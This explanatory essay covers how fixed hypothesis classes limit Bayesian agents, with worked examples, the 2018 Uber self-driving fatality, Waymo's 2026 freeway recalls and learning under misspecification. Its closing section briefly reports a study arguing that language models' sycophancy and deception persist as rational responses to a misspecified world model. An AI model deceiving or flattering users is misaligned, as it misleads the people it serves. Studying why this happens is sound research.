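# Fixed hypothesis spaces and the worlds an AI agent cannot consider

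## What a designer fixes before an agent starts learning

A hypothesis class is the set of possible worlds or models to which a learning agent can assign probability. An agent here is any system that uses observations to predict or act. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for every member of its class and shifts probability among the members as observations arrive, but observations never add a member. If the real environment matches nothing in the class, the agent can observe it for years without finding the right description.

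Someone, usually the designer, has to choose the class of hypotheses before the agent starts learning. The designer also decides, often without thinking of it as a choice, what kinds of things the hypotheses can mention and what the agent can observe. Statisticians have argued about the consequences since at least the mid-twentieth century, and economists, philosophers and AI researchers have since described the same problem in their own terms.

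### Bayes' rule and a prior of zero

The probability an agent gives a hypothesis h before seeing some evidence e is its prior, P(h). The probability it gives h afterwards is its posterior, P(h | e). Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if h were true, and P(e) is the average of P(e | h) over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

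Suppose a program watches a dealer draw playing cards from a box, putting each card back and shuffling before the next draw. The program has two hypotheses: the box holds an ordinary deck, which is half red, with prior probability 999/1000, or an all-red trick deck, with prior probability 1/1000. The first ten cards are all red. The probability of this is 1/1024 with an ordinary deck and 1 with the trick deck, so the posterior for the trick deck is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999/1024), or about 51%. After twenty red cards in a row, it is 99.9%.

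If the trick deck has a prior of zero, the top line of the formula becomes 1 × 0, and the posterior is zero after ten red cards, after twenty and after a million. No evidence, however strong, can raise it, because the formula only multiplies the prior. The statistician Dennis Lindley concluded that priors of zero and one should be kept for matters of logic, which he called Cromwell's rule. He would leave a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, because someone who gave it none would remain unconvinced even if astronauts came home with samples of the cheese.

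### Hypothesis class, ontology and outcome space

The card program has three separate limits. Its hypothesis class is the pair of decks. Its hypotheses are stated in terms of cards that have a rank and a suit and sit in a box, and these kinds of objects, properties and relations make up its ontology. Its outcome space, the set of results its model allows, is the 52 combinations of rank and suit.

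A deck with eight aces is outside the hypothesis class, but the ontology can describe it, so the designer could add it with a line of code. A dealer who picks each card to make the last bet lose is harder to add, because the ontology doesn't include dealers. A six of spades printed in red is outside the outcome space. The program derives color from suit, so its camera software has to record the card as a six of spades or a six of hearts, and the anomaly is lost before learning begins.

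People briefly do something similar. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, flashed playing cards at 28 students, some of the cards with their colors reversed. The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognize a normal card and 114 for a trick card, and 27 of the 28 at some point reported a trick card as a normal one. But they adapted with experience. Students who saw a trick card first needed 360 milliseconds to recognize it, while those who had already seen two or three needed 84. The result deserves some caution because FORRT's replication atlas entry, *On the Perception of Incongruity*, lists only one repeat of the study, from 2011, with a mixed outcome. Still, the students could eventually report a red spade, which the card program can never do.

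### Why designers restrict the class

Designers can have good reason to restrict the hypotheses an agent considers. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain why in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, with the example of a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to use color and softness to predict which papayas are tasty. The newcomer tastes a sample and looks for a rule that fits. If any rule is allowed, the newcomer could choose one that calls a papaya tasty only if its color and softness exactly match those of a tasty papaya in the sample. That rule makes no mistakes on the sample, but in the textbook's example it misjudges half of all other papayas.

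The cure is to choose a hypothesis class before seeing the data, for instance all the rules that draw a rectangle on a chart of color against softness and call everything inside it tasty. Such a restriction is an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations over others that fit the same data. (The textbook's learner picks one rule where a Bayesian spreads probability over many, but both start from a class.)

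Larger classes of rules require more data. If some rule in a finite class is exactly right, then ln(size of class / δ) / ε examples are enough to find a rule with an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε and δ are both 5%, 199 examples are enough for a class of a thousand rules, and only 337 for a class of a million. The class of all C++ programs up to a billion bits long needs around 14 billion. In *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, Pour and Ben-David (2025) propose a method for very large classes that relies more on the data and less on prior assumptions, though it too starts from a set of candidate models.

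### How a world can be out of reach

The program could represent the all-red deck but assigned it a prior of zero. This is the easiest case to repair, because the designer only has to change that prior.

Having no vocabulary for a possibility is different from giving it probability zero, and *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, by the economist Schipper, shows how to tell the two apart by behavior. Suppose someone is buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit, and there are three draft contracts. The first leaves the cost of the suit with the buyer. The second puts it on the seller. The third also puts it on the seller, but has the buyer pay the seller a bonus if no suit ever comes. A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero is indifferent between the first two drafts but objects to the third, because that buyer is certain of having to pay the bonus. A buyer who has never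 conceived of the lawsuit is indifferent among all three. That indifference would require both the lawsuit and its absence to have probability zero, which no assignment of probabilities allows.

The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this limited awareness and give a historical example. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the effect of burning coal on the climate played no part in the decision, though it would now be among the best reasons for it. Their definition covers anything a person could not factor into a decision at the time without more evidence or thought, whether they lacked the concept or overlooked it. This breadth seems right for software, because a program behaves the same whether its designer lacked the concept of a spiteful dealer or forgot about it.

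A world can also have a positive prior that is too small to matter.

[Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph on Steele and Stefánsson contains a garbled phrase. It should read: "For software the breadth seems right: a program behaves the same whether its designer lacked the concept of a spiteful dealer or forgot about it."]

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, discuss predictors for a stream of zeros and ones whose odds change abruptly at unknown moments. The predictor needs a prior over the number of changes, k. They call a prior that shrinks like 1/2^k "very dogmatic" and prefer one that shrinks roughly like 1/k^1.5. For a hundred changes, the first gives a probability of about 1 in 10^30 and the second about 1 in 3,500. In the card game, each red card doubles the odds of the trick deck against the ordinary one,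 so it takes about 12 red cards to bring a prior of 1 in 3,500 to even odds, and about 100 for a prior of 1 in 10^30. More data does help here, but an agent that starts at 1 in 10^30 and must act after thirty cards will do about as well as one that started at zero.

### Realizability and misspecification

Realizability is the assumption that the hypothesis class includes the true environment and that the prior gives it positive probability. Game theorists call the corresponding property a grain of truth. Misspecification means that no hypothesis in the class matches the true environment. Giving a hypothesis a prior of zero has the same effect as leaving it out of the class, while a tiny positive prior on the true environment still satisfies realizability, even if it helps little in practice.

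The assumption is very strong if taken literally. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent within an environment is smaller than that environment, so it cannot hold one exact model of it, let alone every model it might need. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, saw a related limit. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, he meant the theory for "small worlds", where it is always feasible to consider the consequences before acting, and thought it preposterous to treat every world as small.

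A designer could add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true, but Bayes' rule needs the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "something else" gives no probability for the next card. George Barnard made this point in a discussion that Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces. Lindley replied that a posterior holds only among the hypotheses suggested so far, and that if somebody turns up tomorrow with a brilliant new one, "of course we bring it in". Maurice Bartlett objected that this would be inconsistent.

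Wenmackers and Romeijn later wrote rules for adding new hypotheses by splitting each one off from the catch-all. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that their scheme loses the usual guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, and offers a variant that keeps a version of that guarantee. In both schemes, someone still has to propose each new hypothesis.

### What Bayesian learning guarantees anyway

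One guarantee for Bayesian mixtures does not require realizability. A Bayesian mixture predicts by averaging its hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current posteriors. Its total log loss exceeds that of any listed hypothesis h by at most log(1/prior(h)). Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what then happened. With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, so a predictor loses one bit if it gave the outcome 50% and nothing if it gave it 100%.

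The proof starts from the probability the mixture gives to a whole sequence of observations, which is the sum, over all hypotheses, of each hypothesis's prior times the probability it gives to the sequence. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for h. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the bound.

For a prior of 1/1000, the bound is log2(1000), or 9.97 bits. If the deck in the box is all red, the all-red hypothesis loses nothing. The mixture's total loss is 4.96 bits after five cards, 8.98 after ten and 9.96 after twenty, and it never exceeds the bound. If the prior is zero, the mixture loses one bit on every card, so its total loss grows without limit.

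The proof does not require any hypothesis to be true. Kakade and Ng prove similar bounds for linear and logistic regression in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, even when an adversary picks the data. These models have continuous parameters, so no single parameter setting has positive prior probability, and the allowance grows only logarithmically with the number of observations.

The guarantee is only relative to the best hypothesis on the list, though, and that hypothesis may be poor. Suppose the box holds a deck that is 90% red. The first black card rules out the all-red hypothesis for good, and from then on the program gives red a probability of 50%. The bound holds easily, since the program does almost exactly as well as its "ordinary deck" hypothesis. But its probabilities are not calibrated, because red comes up 90% of the time when the program gives it a 50% chance. The program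 also assigns a probability of 1 to the wrong answer about the hidden variable, the kind of deck in the box. These errors lead to bad actions too. If the program is offered a bet that wins $3 on black and loses $2 on red, it calculates an average gain of 50 cents, accepts, and loses an average of $1.50 per bet.

Demski and Garrabrant list other problems that can arise without realizability, including a posterior that oscillates forever and mistaken conclusions about what causes what. Guarantees about actions exist, but they tend to assume realizability. For example, Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* bounds the losses of a predictor that chooses actions, provided the true distribution belongs to the class.

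When an agent fails because the world lies outside its hypotheses, we can ask who set the limit, whether the agent could have noticed it, and whether more data helped. In the card game, the designer set the limit. The program can't detect the error from its score, because a 50% prediction loses exactly one bit whichever color comes up, and that is also the expected loss under its hypotheses. A count of red cards would reveal the error, but only if the designer had included one. More data doesn't help, because the prediction stays the same after the first black card, even after ten thousand cards.

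## The 2018 Uber crash: a fixed list of road users and their goals

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide avenue where there was no crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her from then on. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it predicted that she would be in the car's path only when it was too late to stop.

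The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's log. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the software's label and prediction for the woman at each moment. Few accidents provide such direct evidence of the possibilities a machine could consider.

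### Four labels and their goals

When radar, cameras or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) detected an object, the software gave it one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. It then generated several possible paths for the object, based on a goal typical of that label and on the object's tracking history (where the sensors had already located it). For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to continue along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed its plan.

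If an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history and started over from the new label. The software gave objects labeled "other" no goal, assumed they would stay where they were, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a midblock crossing, but only from the person's measured velocity, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The NTSB's statement that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" is therefore a little too strong.

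The NTSB does not describe the software as Bayesian, so the term "prior" applies only loosely. But the labels and goals functioned as a hypothesis class because they determined which futures the car could plan for.

### The last six seconds

The car was traveling at about 44 mph in the right lane, and the woman was walking toward that lane from the median on its left. These are the changes in label and prediction that the NTSB lists:

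| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays in place |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying in place and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
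| 1.5 | Other | Stays in place, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software made only two predictions about where she would go, and neither put her in front of the car. After most label changes, it had no history of her movement, so it predicted that she would stay in place. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software used the typical goal and predicted a path along the left lane. The sensors recorded her steady movement across the road, but the software split that record into pieces too short to be useful.

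At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane, and the software labeled her "other" again. It planned to steer around her to the right, which is sensible for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right. At 1.2 seconds it changed the label back to "bicycle", this time predicting a path in the car's lane, and the planned maneuver was no longer possible.

Uber's design treated this as an emergency, meaning a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent false alarms from causing extreme maneuvers. The software did not alert the operator when this delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software still could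 not avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, as designed. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car traveling at 39 mph.

Under Uber's limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to build to full strength, so braking without the delay, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph by the time it hit. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have helped much more. By rough arithmetic from the logged speeds, the car was then about 48 meters from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42 meters without exceeding the limits.

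### The official cause and Uber's changes

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's drug-impaired decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB included the software's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path in its findings, but not in the probable cause, and treated it as a known kind of limitation whose risks Uber had failed to manage.

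Uber's staff knew that pedestrians jaywalk, but the company had not turned that knowledge into a goal that the software could assign to a pedestrian. Uber used motorized dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was driving. The company also had long experience of the route, which its test cars had driven about 50,000 times.

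The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. So a much simpler system, with no elaborate model of what road users want, might have saved her.

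When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, its software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock, and it kept an object's history when the label changed. Uber had also removed the one-second suppression and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In a simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked more than four seconds before it, in time to prevent the collision. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual report on the crash, mentions that the new version contained other changes too. So the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from the added goal.

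### "Other" as a catch-all hypothesis

The label "other" worked as a catch-all hypothesis that an object was none of the kinds on the list. The NTSB explains that because such objects were unknown, their direction of travel was also unknown. A prediction that reflected this uncertainty would have allowed the object to go anywhere. Uber's designers instead had the software assume that it would stay still, which is a very specific prediction and wrong for anything that moves.

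A catch-all makes no prediction of its own, so they had to supply one. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists include a catch-all among their hypotheses to stay open-minded. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) reports that he suggested giving it no numerical prior, unlike the other hypotheses. In the paper's own version, the catch-all is the set of all probability distributions over the evidence that no listed hypothesis covers, and it has no further content.

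Such a set is too broad to test. Suppose an object labeled "other" moves a meter to the right. Some distributions in the set make that movement almost certain and others almost impossible, so the movement isn't evidence for or against the catch-all as a whole. The catch-all is also too broad to guide action, because it leaves open whether braking or steering is more likely to end in a collision.

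A designer can still attach an action to the catch-all without attaching a prediction. For example, the car could slow down whenever its labels fit badly. In Tempe the label alternated several times in about a second, which was good evidence that none of the labels fit well, and simply counting the changes would have revealed the problem. The drawback is more false alarms, which Uber was trying to prevent when it suppressed braking. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms did not increase after it removed the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

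### How an agent could add a hypothesis later

Slowing down is a stopgap, because the agent still needs a new hypothesis to predict what the unknown object will do. It then has to decide what to do with the probabilities it has already assigned. Bayes' rule can't determine this, because an unlisted hypothesis in effect has a prior of zero.

The philosopher John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, which holds some probability in reserve. Each new theory gets a share of that reserve, and the probabilities of the old theories stay the same. Wenmackers and Romeijn report that Earman wasn't satisfied with this, partly because later theories would get smaller and smaller shares.

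Economists call a different answer reverse Bayesianism, after Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. When people become aware of a new possibility, the old ones give up probability in proportion. If A was twice as probable as B before, it is still twice as probable afterwards:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

In later work, Karni and Vierø write that a person's attitudes to risk and beliefs about the relative likelihood of the old events stay the same after the change.

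Wenmackers and Romeijn use a similar rule and give the example of a food inspector. The inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of being infected if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.2^5, or 0.00032, for a careless kitchen and 0.01^5, or one in ten billion, for a careful one. If she began with even odds, she should now favor "careless" by 3.2 million to 1.

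Then she has another idea. The test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would come out positive. Suppose she decides that she would have given this a probability of 1 in 1,000 at the start. The two old hypotheses shrink from 0.5 to 0.4995 each, and she scores all three against the five results:

- contaminated strips: 0.001 × 1 = 0.001
- careless kitchen: 0.4995 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.00016
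- careful kitchen: 0.4995 × 0.0000000001 ≈ 0.00000000005

Dividing each by the total gives about 86% for contaminated strips and 14% for a careless kitchen. The odds of a careless kitchen against a careful one are still 3.2 million to 1.

The calculation works only because the inspector kept her five results and could score the new hypothesis against them. Uber's software discarded an object's history whenever it gave the object a new label, which is when that history would have been most useful. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is a weakness in the example, because reverse Bayesianism keeps the odds among the old hypotheses fixed but provides no starting weight for the new one. With a starting weight of 1 in 100,000, the posterior for contaminated strips would be only 6%.

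Philosophers have also criticized the part that the rule does fix. Anna Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (2021) describes a guest in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing from the shower and gives 50% to Bob and 50% to the landlord. Bob is the only tenant the guest knows of, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 50%. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be a second tenant. If the second tenant gets 20% and Bob and the landlord keep their even odds, each of them gets 40%. "A tenant" now gets 60% and "the landlord" 40%, so those odds are no longer even. The guest can preserve the odds between Bob and the landlord, or those between a tenant and the landlord, but not both.

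Uber's repair would raise the same question for a system that used probabilities. Suppose every pedestrian in the system's model uses crosswalks, and an engineer adds pedestrians who cross midblock. The engineer must choose whether to keep the odds of "pedestrian" against "bicyclist" or the odds of "pedestrian at a crosswalk" against "bicyclist", and reverse Bayesianism does not determine which.

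Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be a good reason to change the relative odds of the old ones. In one example, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposed to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend points out that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. This possibility should make an affair less probable relative to an innocent friendship, although both were on the list from the beginning. A defender of the rule could reply that the party changes how well "they are just friends" explains the visit, and that this is a matter of evidence. That seems to describe what happens correctly, but it also means that the old odds can change.

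Both objections depend on a new possibility that falls under an old hypothesis, as the second tenant falls under "a tenant" and the party under "just friends". The inspector avoids this problem as long as "careless kitchen" means exactly that each test has a 20% chance of being positive. If it only means that the cooks are careless, the strips could be contaminated as well. So the rule is most defensible when every hypothesis specifies exact probabilities for the evidence, which is easier to arrange in a program than in a person's head.

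The economists Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the rule in another direction by allowing a discovery to rule out some states that the person had thought possible. But someone still has to propose the new hypothesis, and for Uber's cars, engineers did so only after a fatal crash.

### Rare events in driving systems of 2025 and 2026

Uber's engineers assigned a typical goal to each label, but developers of driving systems now commonly train neural networks on recorded traffic to predict how road users will move. A trained network can learn to predict midblock crossings from examples without anyone naming them. It will do worse on events that the recordings rarely contain, so developers also train and test their systems on simulated scenes. These scenes help with the rare events that someone thinks to simulate, or that the simulator can produce.

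Freeway construction zones are a useful test because they are uncommon per mile of driving but a large fleet meets them regularly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had repeated trouble with them. It described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed in July 2026 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. In April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off a closed lane.

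Waymo said the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In June it updated the software to recognize construction zones better and give them more weight. The update also made cars slow down when they detected that they *might* be in a construction zone. Uber's software in 2018 had no similarly cautious default for objects it labeled "other".

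The fix was not enough. Recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). In one case, on November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

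Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, and that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. It filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles and was still working on a remedy when Claims Journal published *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) on November 23.

These failures are harder to interpret than the one in Tempe. Waymo's software clearly had some representation of a construction zone, since the June update made it better at recognizing them. It may have failed to recognize certain closures because they looked unlike those it had learned, or it may have recognized them and then given priority to something else. The two explanations call for different repairs, and the public accounts of the November incidents don't establish which is right.

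In some of Waymo's other recalls, recognition was not the whole problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that could detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but not stop. A longer list of road situations would not by itself fix that. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* includes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's software update for school buses had worked, because most of the violations came after it.

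Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and what Paoletto called "other complex roadway conditions". The last item is also a catch-all, and someone will have to specify which conditions it includes before anyone can test a car on them.

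## Bayesian learning when every listed model is false

Bayes' rule keeps shifting probability among the models on an agent's list even if all of them are false. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, with enough data, the agent usually becomes nearly certain of the listed model, or models, closest to the truth.

### KL divergence and Berk's theorem

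"Closest" here refers to KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. If an outcome x has true probability p(x) and a model gives it q(x), the model's KL divergence from the truth is

KL = the sum, over all outcomes x, of p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

The KL divergence of a model from the true probabilities is the average extra log loss per observation from using the model instead of those probabilities. It is zero for a perfect model and positive for any other. Suppose a coin is fair and a model gives heads a probability of 60%. The KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020. For a model that gives heads a probability of 30%, it is about 0.087.

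Each observation multiplies the odds between two models by the ratio of the probabilities the models assigned to it. It therefore adds a term to the log odds, and as observations accumulate, the average term approaches the difference between the models' KL divergences from the true distribution. So the odds in favor of the closer model grow exponentially. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version of this result for models with infinitely many parameters in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006).

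More data identifies the best model on the list but does not improve the list. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this with a badly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate. Jewson also notes that a misspecified model produces inaccurate uncertainty estimates, so a 95% interval may not contain even the best-fitting value 95% of the time.

The model with the smallest KL divergence may not be the best one to act on, because KL divergence doesn't account for the consequences of errors. If a danger arises on one trip in a thousand and a model assigns it a probability of one in ten thousand, the model's KL divergence from the truth is only 0.0014. That is less than the divergence of a model that assigns a 53% probability to a fair coin landing heads.

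### Two lists of false coins

Suppose a program watches a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, with equal priors, that the coin lands heads 30% of the time or 60% of the time. Each head doubles the odds for 60%, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. On average the odds grow by a factor of about e^0.067 per flip, where 0.067 is the difference between the two KL divergences above. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds for 60% are about 800 to 1.

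In a run this short, the odds still depend on luck. With 45 heads they are only 1.5 to 1, and with 55 they are more than 400,000 to 1. After 1,000 flips, half of them heads, the odds are about 10^29 to 1. The program has found the better of its two hypotheses, but its predictions are still off by ten percentage points.

If the two hypotheses are instead 25% and 75%, they are equally far from the true value of 50%. Each head triples the odds for 75%, and each tail divides them by three, so the odds are 3 to the power of heads minus tails. That difference is a random walk, moving up or down by one at every flip. After 100 flips it is typically about 10 in size, which gives odds of 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1, for one hypothesis or the other.

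Luck determines which hypothesis is ahead, and the lead keeps changing. It changes on average three or four times in the first 100 flips and about 39 times in the first 10,000. After 10,000 flips, the typical odds are about 5 × 10^47 to 1. Berk allows for cases like this, where models tie for closest to the truth and the posterior need not settle on one of them.

Before the first flip, this program gives heads its true probability of 50%, the average of its two hypotheses. Learning from the flips makes its predictions worse. The bound on its total log loss still holds, but always predicting 50% would usually give a lower loss.

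A false list can also slow learning when one hypothesis is clearly closer to the truth. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives an example in which the only two hypotheses are that a coin has a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. If the true chance is 60%, then about one time in ten, 50 flips will support the 20% hypothesis at least as well as the 80% one. If the true chance is 80%, this almost never happens.

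### Uneven noise and a slower learning rate

Such delays can become severe with many hypotheses instead of two. Statisticians often assume that Bayesian learning will end up near the closest listed model, but fairly ordinary problems can violate the conditions of the theorems behind this assumption. The published version of the same study, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), demonstrates this for regression, the standard way of fitting a curve to data.

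In the simplest experiment, the true curve is a flat line at zero. The researchers simulated a coin flip for each data point. On heads, they picked x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to zero plus random noise. On tails, they put the point at exactly (0, 0), with no noise. The noise is therefore uneven, but every model on the list assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. The list contains polynomials up to degree 50, so it includes the flat line.

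With 100 data points, standard Bayesian learning overfit, producing a wavy curve that followed the noise, even though half of the data lay exactly on the correct curve. It did well when it learned only from the noisy points.

The main experiments used 50 or 100 candidate variables, only four of which affected the outcome. With 50 variables, standard Bayesian learning's average squared error over the first 100 data points was about three times that of the best model on the list, and its errors were larger than the posterior implied. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data with 100 variables than with 50. When the noise was even across data points, the extra variables made almost no difference.

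The example of the 25% and 75% coins suggests the cause, because there too an average of false models was closer to the truth than either model alone. In the regression problem, the wavy curves lie close together near x = 0, where half the data are, and spread apart elsewhere. Their average therefore predicts little variation at x = 0 and much more at other points. This matches the uneven noise, which no single model on the list can do. The average has a lower log loss than the flat line, so Bayes' rule favors the wavy curves, although each describes the data badly. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression.

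Their repair is to make the agent learn more slowly. They raise the probability of the evidence to a power η, the learning rate:

P(h | e) is proportional to P(e | h)^η × P(h)

Setting η to 1 gives the standard rule, and at 0 the agent never learns. In the example with 25% and 75%, an η of 0.1 would turn odds of 59,000 to 1 into odds of 3 to 1.

The SafeBayes algorithm chooses η by trying a range of values and, for each one, predicting the data points one at a time. It scores the hypotheses in the posterior separately and averages their losses, instead of scoring their averaged prediction, so a posterior gets a good score only if its hypotheses predict well on their own. In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and performed very well. Ordinary Bayesian methods of choosing η failed because they score the misleading averaged prediction.

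In the 2014 version of the study, Grünwald and van Ommen admit that the example is "evilly chosen", and the effect shrinks when the easy points have a little noise. The experiments also used finite lists and samples, so they can't prove that standard Bayesian learning would fail forever on an infinite list. But in later work cited in the 2017 paper, SafeBayes substantially outperformed the standard method on several real data sets. Grünwald and van Ommen concede in their *Supplementary material* that SafeBayes can't solve some problems of misspecification either.

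Lowering the learning rate also doesn't add any models to the list. In the polynomial experiment, the best listed model is the flat line with a single noise level, halfway between the two true noise levels. So even when SafeBayes finds this model, its predictions overstate the noise at x = 0 and understate it everywhere else.

### When the agent's actions produce its data

In these examples, the agent's beliefs have no effect on the data. But when an agent can act, its actions partly determine what it observes, so a false model can lead to actions whose results appear to support that model.

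Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give the example of an instructor who praises good performances and criticizes bad ones. The student's performances vary at random, and the instructor's comments don't affect them. Because extreme results are uncommon, the student usually does better after a bad performance and worse after a good one. An instructor whose model leaves this out will conclude that criticism helps and praise harms. The instructor then criticizes more often and keeps seeing the same pattern.

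Esponda and Pouzo define a Berk–Nash equilibrium as one in which each player's strategy is the best one given that player's beliefs. Those beliefs must put all their probability on whichever of the models the player can consider have the smallest KL divergence from what the strategies actually produce. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, it does not require the beliefs to be correct. If players who learn by Bayes' rule settle into stable behavior, that behavior is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

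The main numerical example, based on earlier work by the economist Nyarko, is a monopolist who can charge a price of 2 or 10 and has no costs. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price is clearly better. The monopolist assumes that average sales equal a − b × price, but considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and b from 3 to 3.5. The true values are 42 and 4.

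Suppose the monopolist always charges 2. The best fit is then a = 40 and b = 3, which gives the right sales at that price but predicts sales of 10 units at the high price of 10, for revenue of 100. So the monopolist raises the price to 10 but sells only 2 units on average. Every listed line that fits this result implies that the low price would earn more, so the monopolist goes back to 2.

Neither price is stable on its own. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one. The best fit to the resulting data is a = 40 and b = 10/3:

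| | Price 2 | Price 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True average sales | 34 | 2 |
| Predicted average sales | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| True average revenue | 68 | 20 |
| Predicted average revenue | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The two prices look equally good to the monopolist, who has no reason to change. The mistake costs only about 2% of revenue here, but the monopolist never corrects it, even after endlessly trying the high price, because the right line isn't on the list.

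### Sycophancy and deception in language models

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply a generalization of this theory to language models in *Epistemic Traps*. They argue that sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and deception persist despite training because both are rational responses to a misspecified model of the world.

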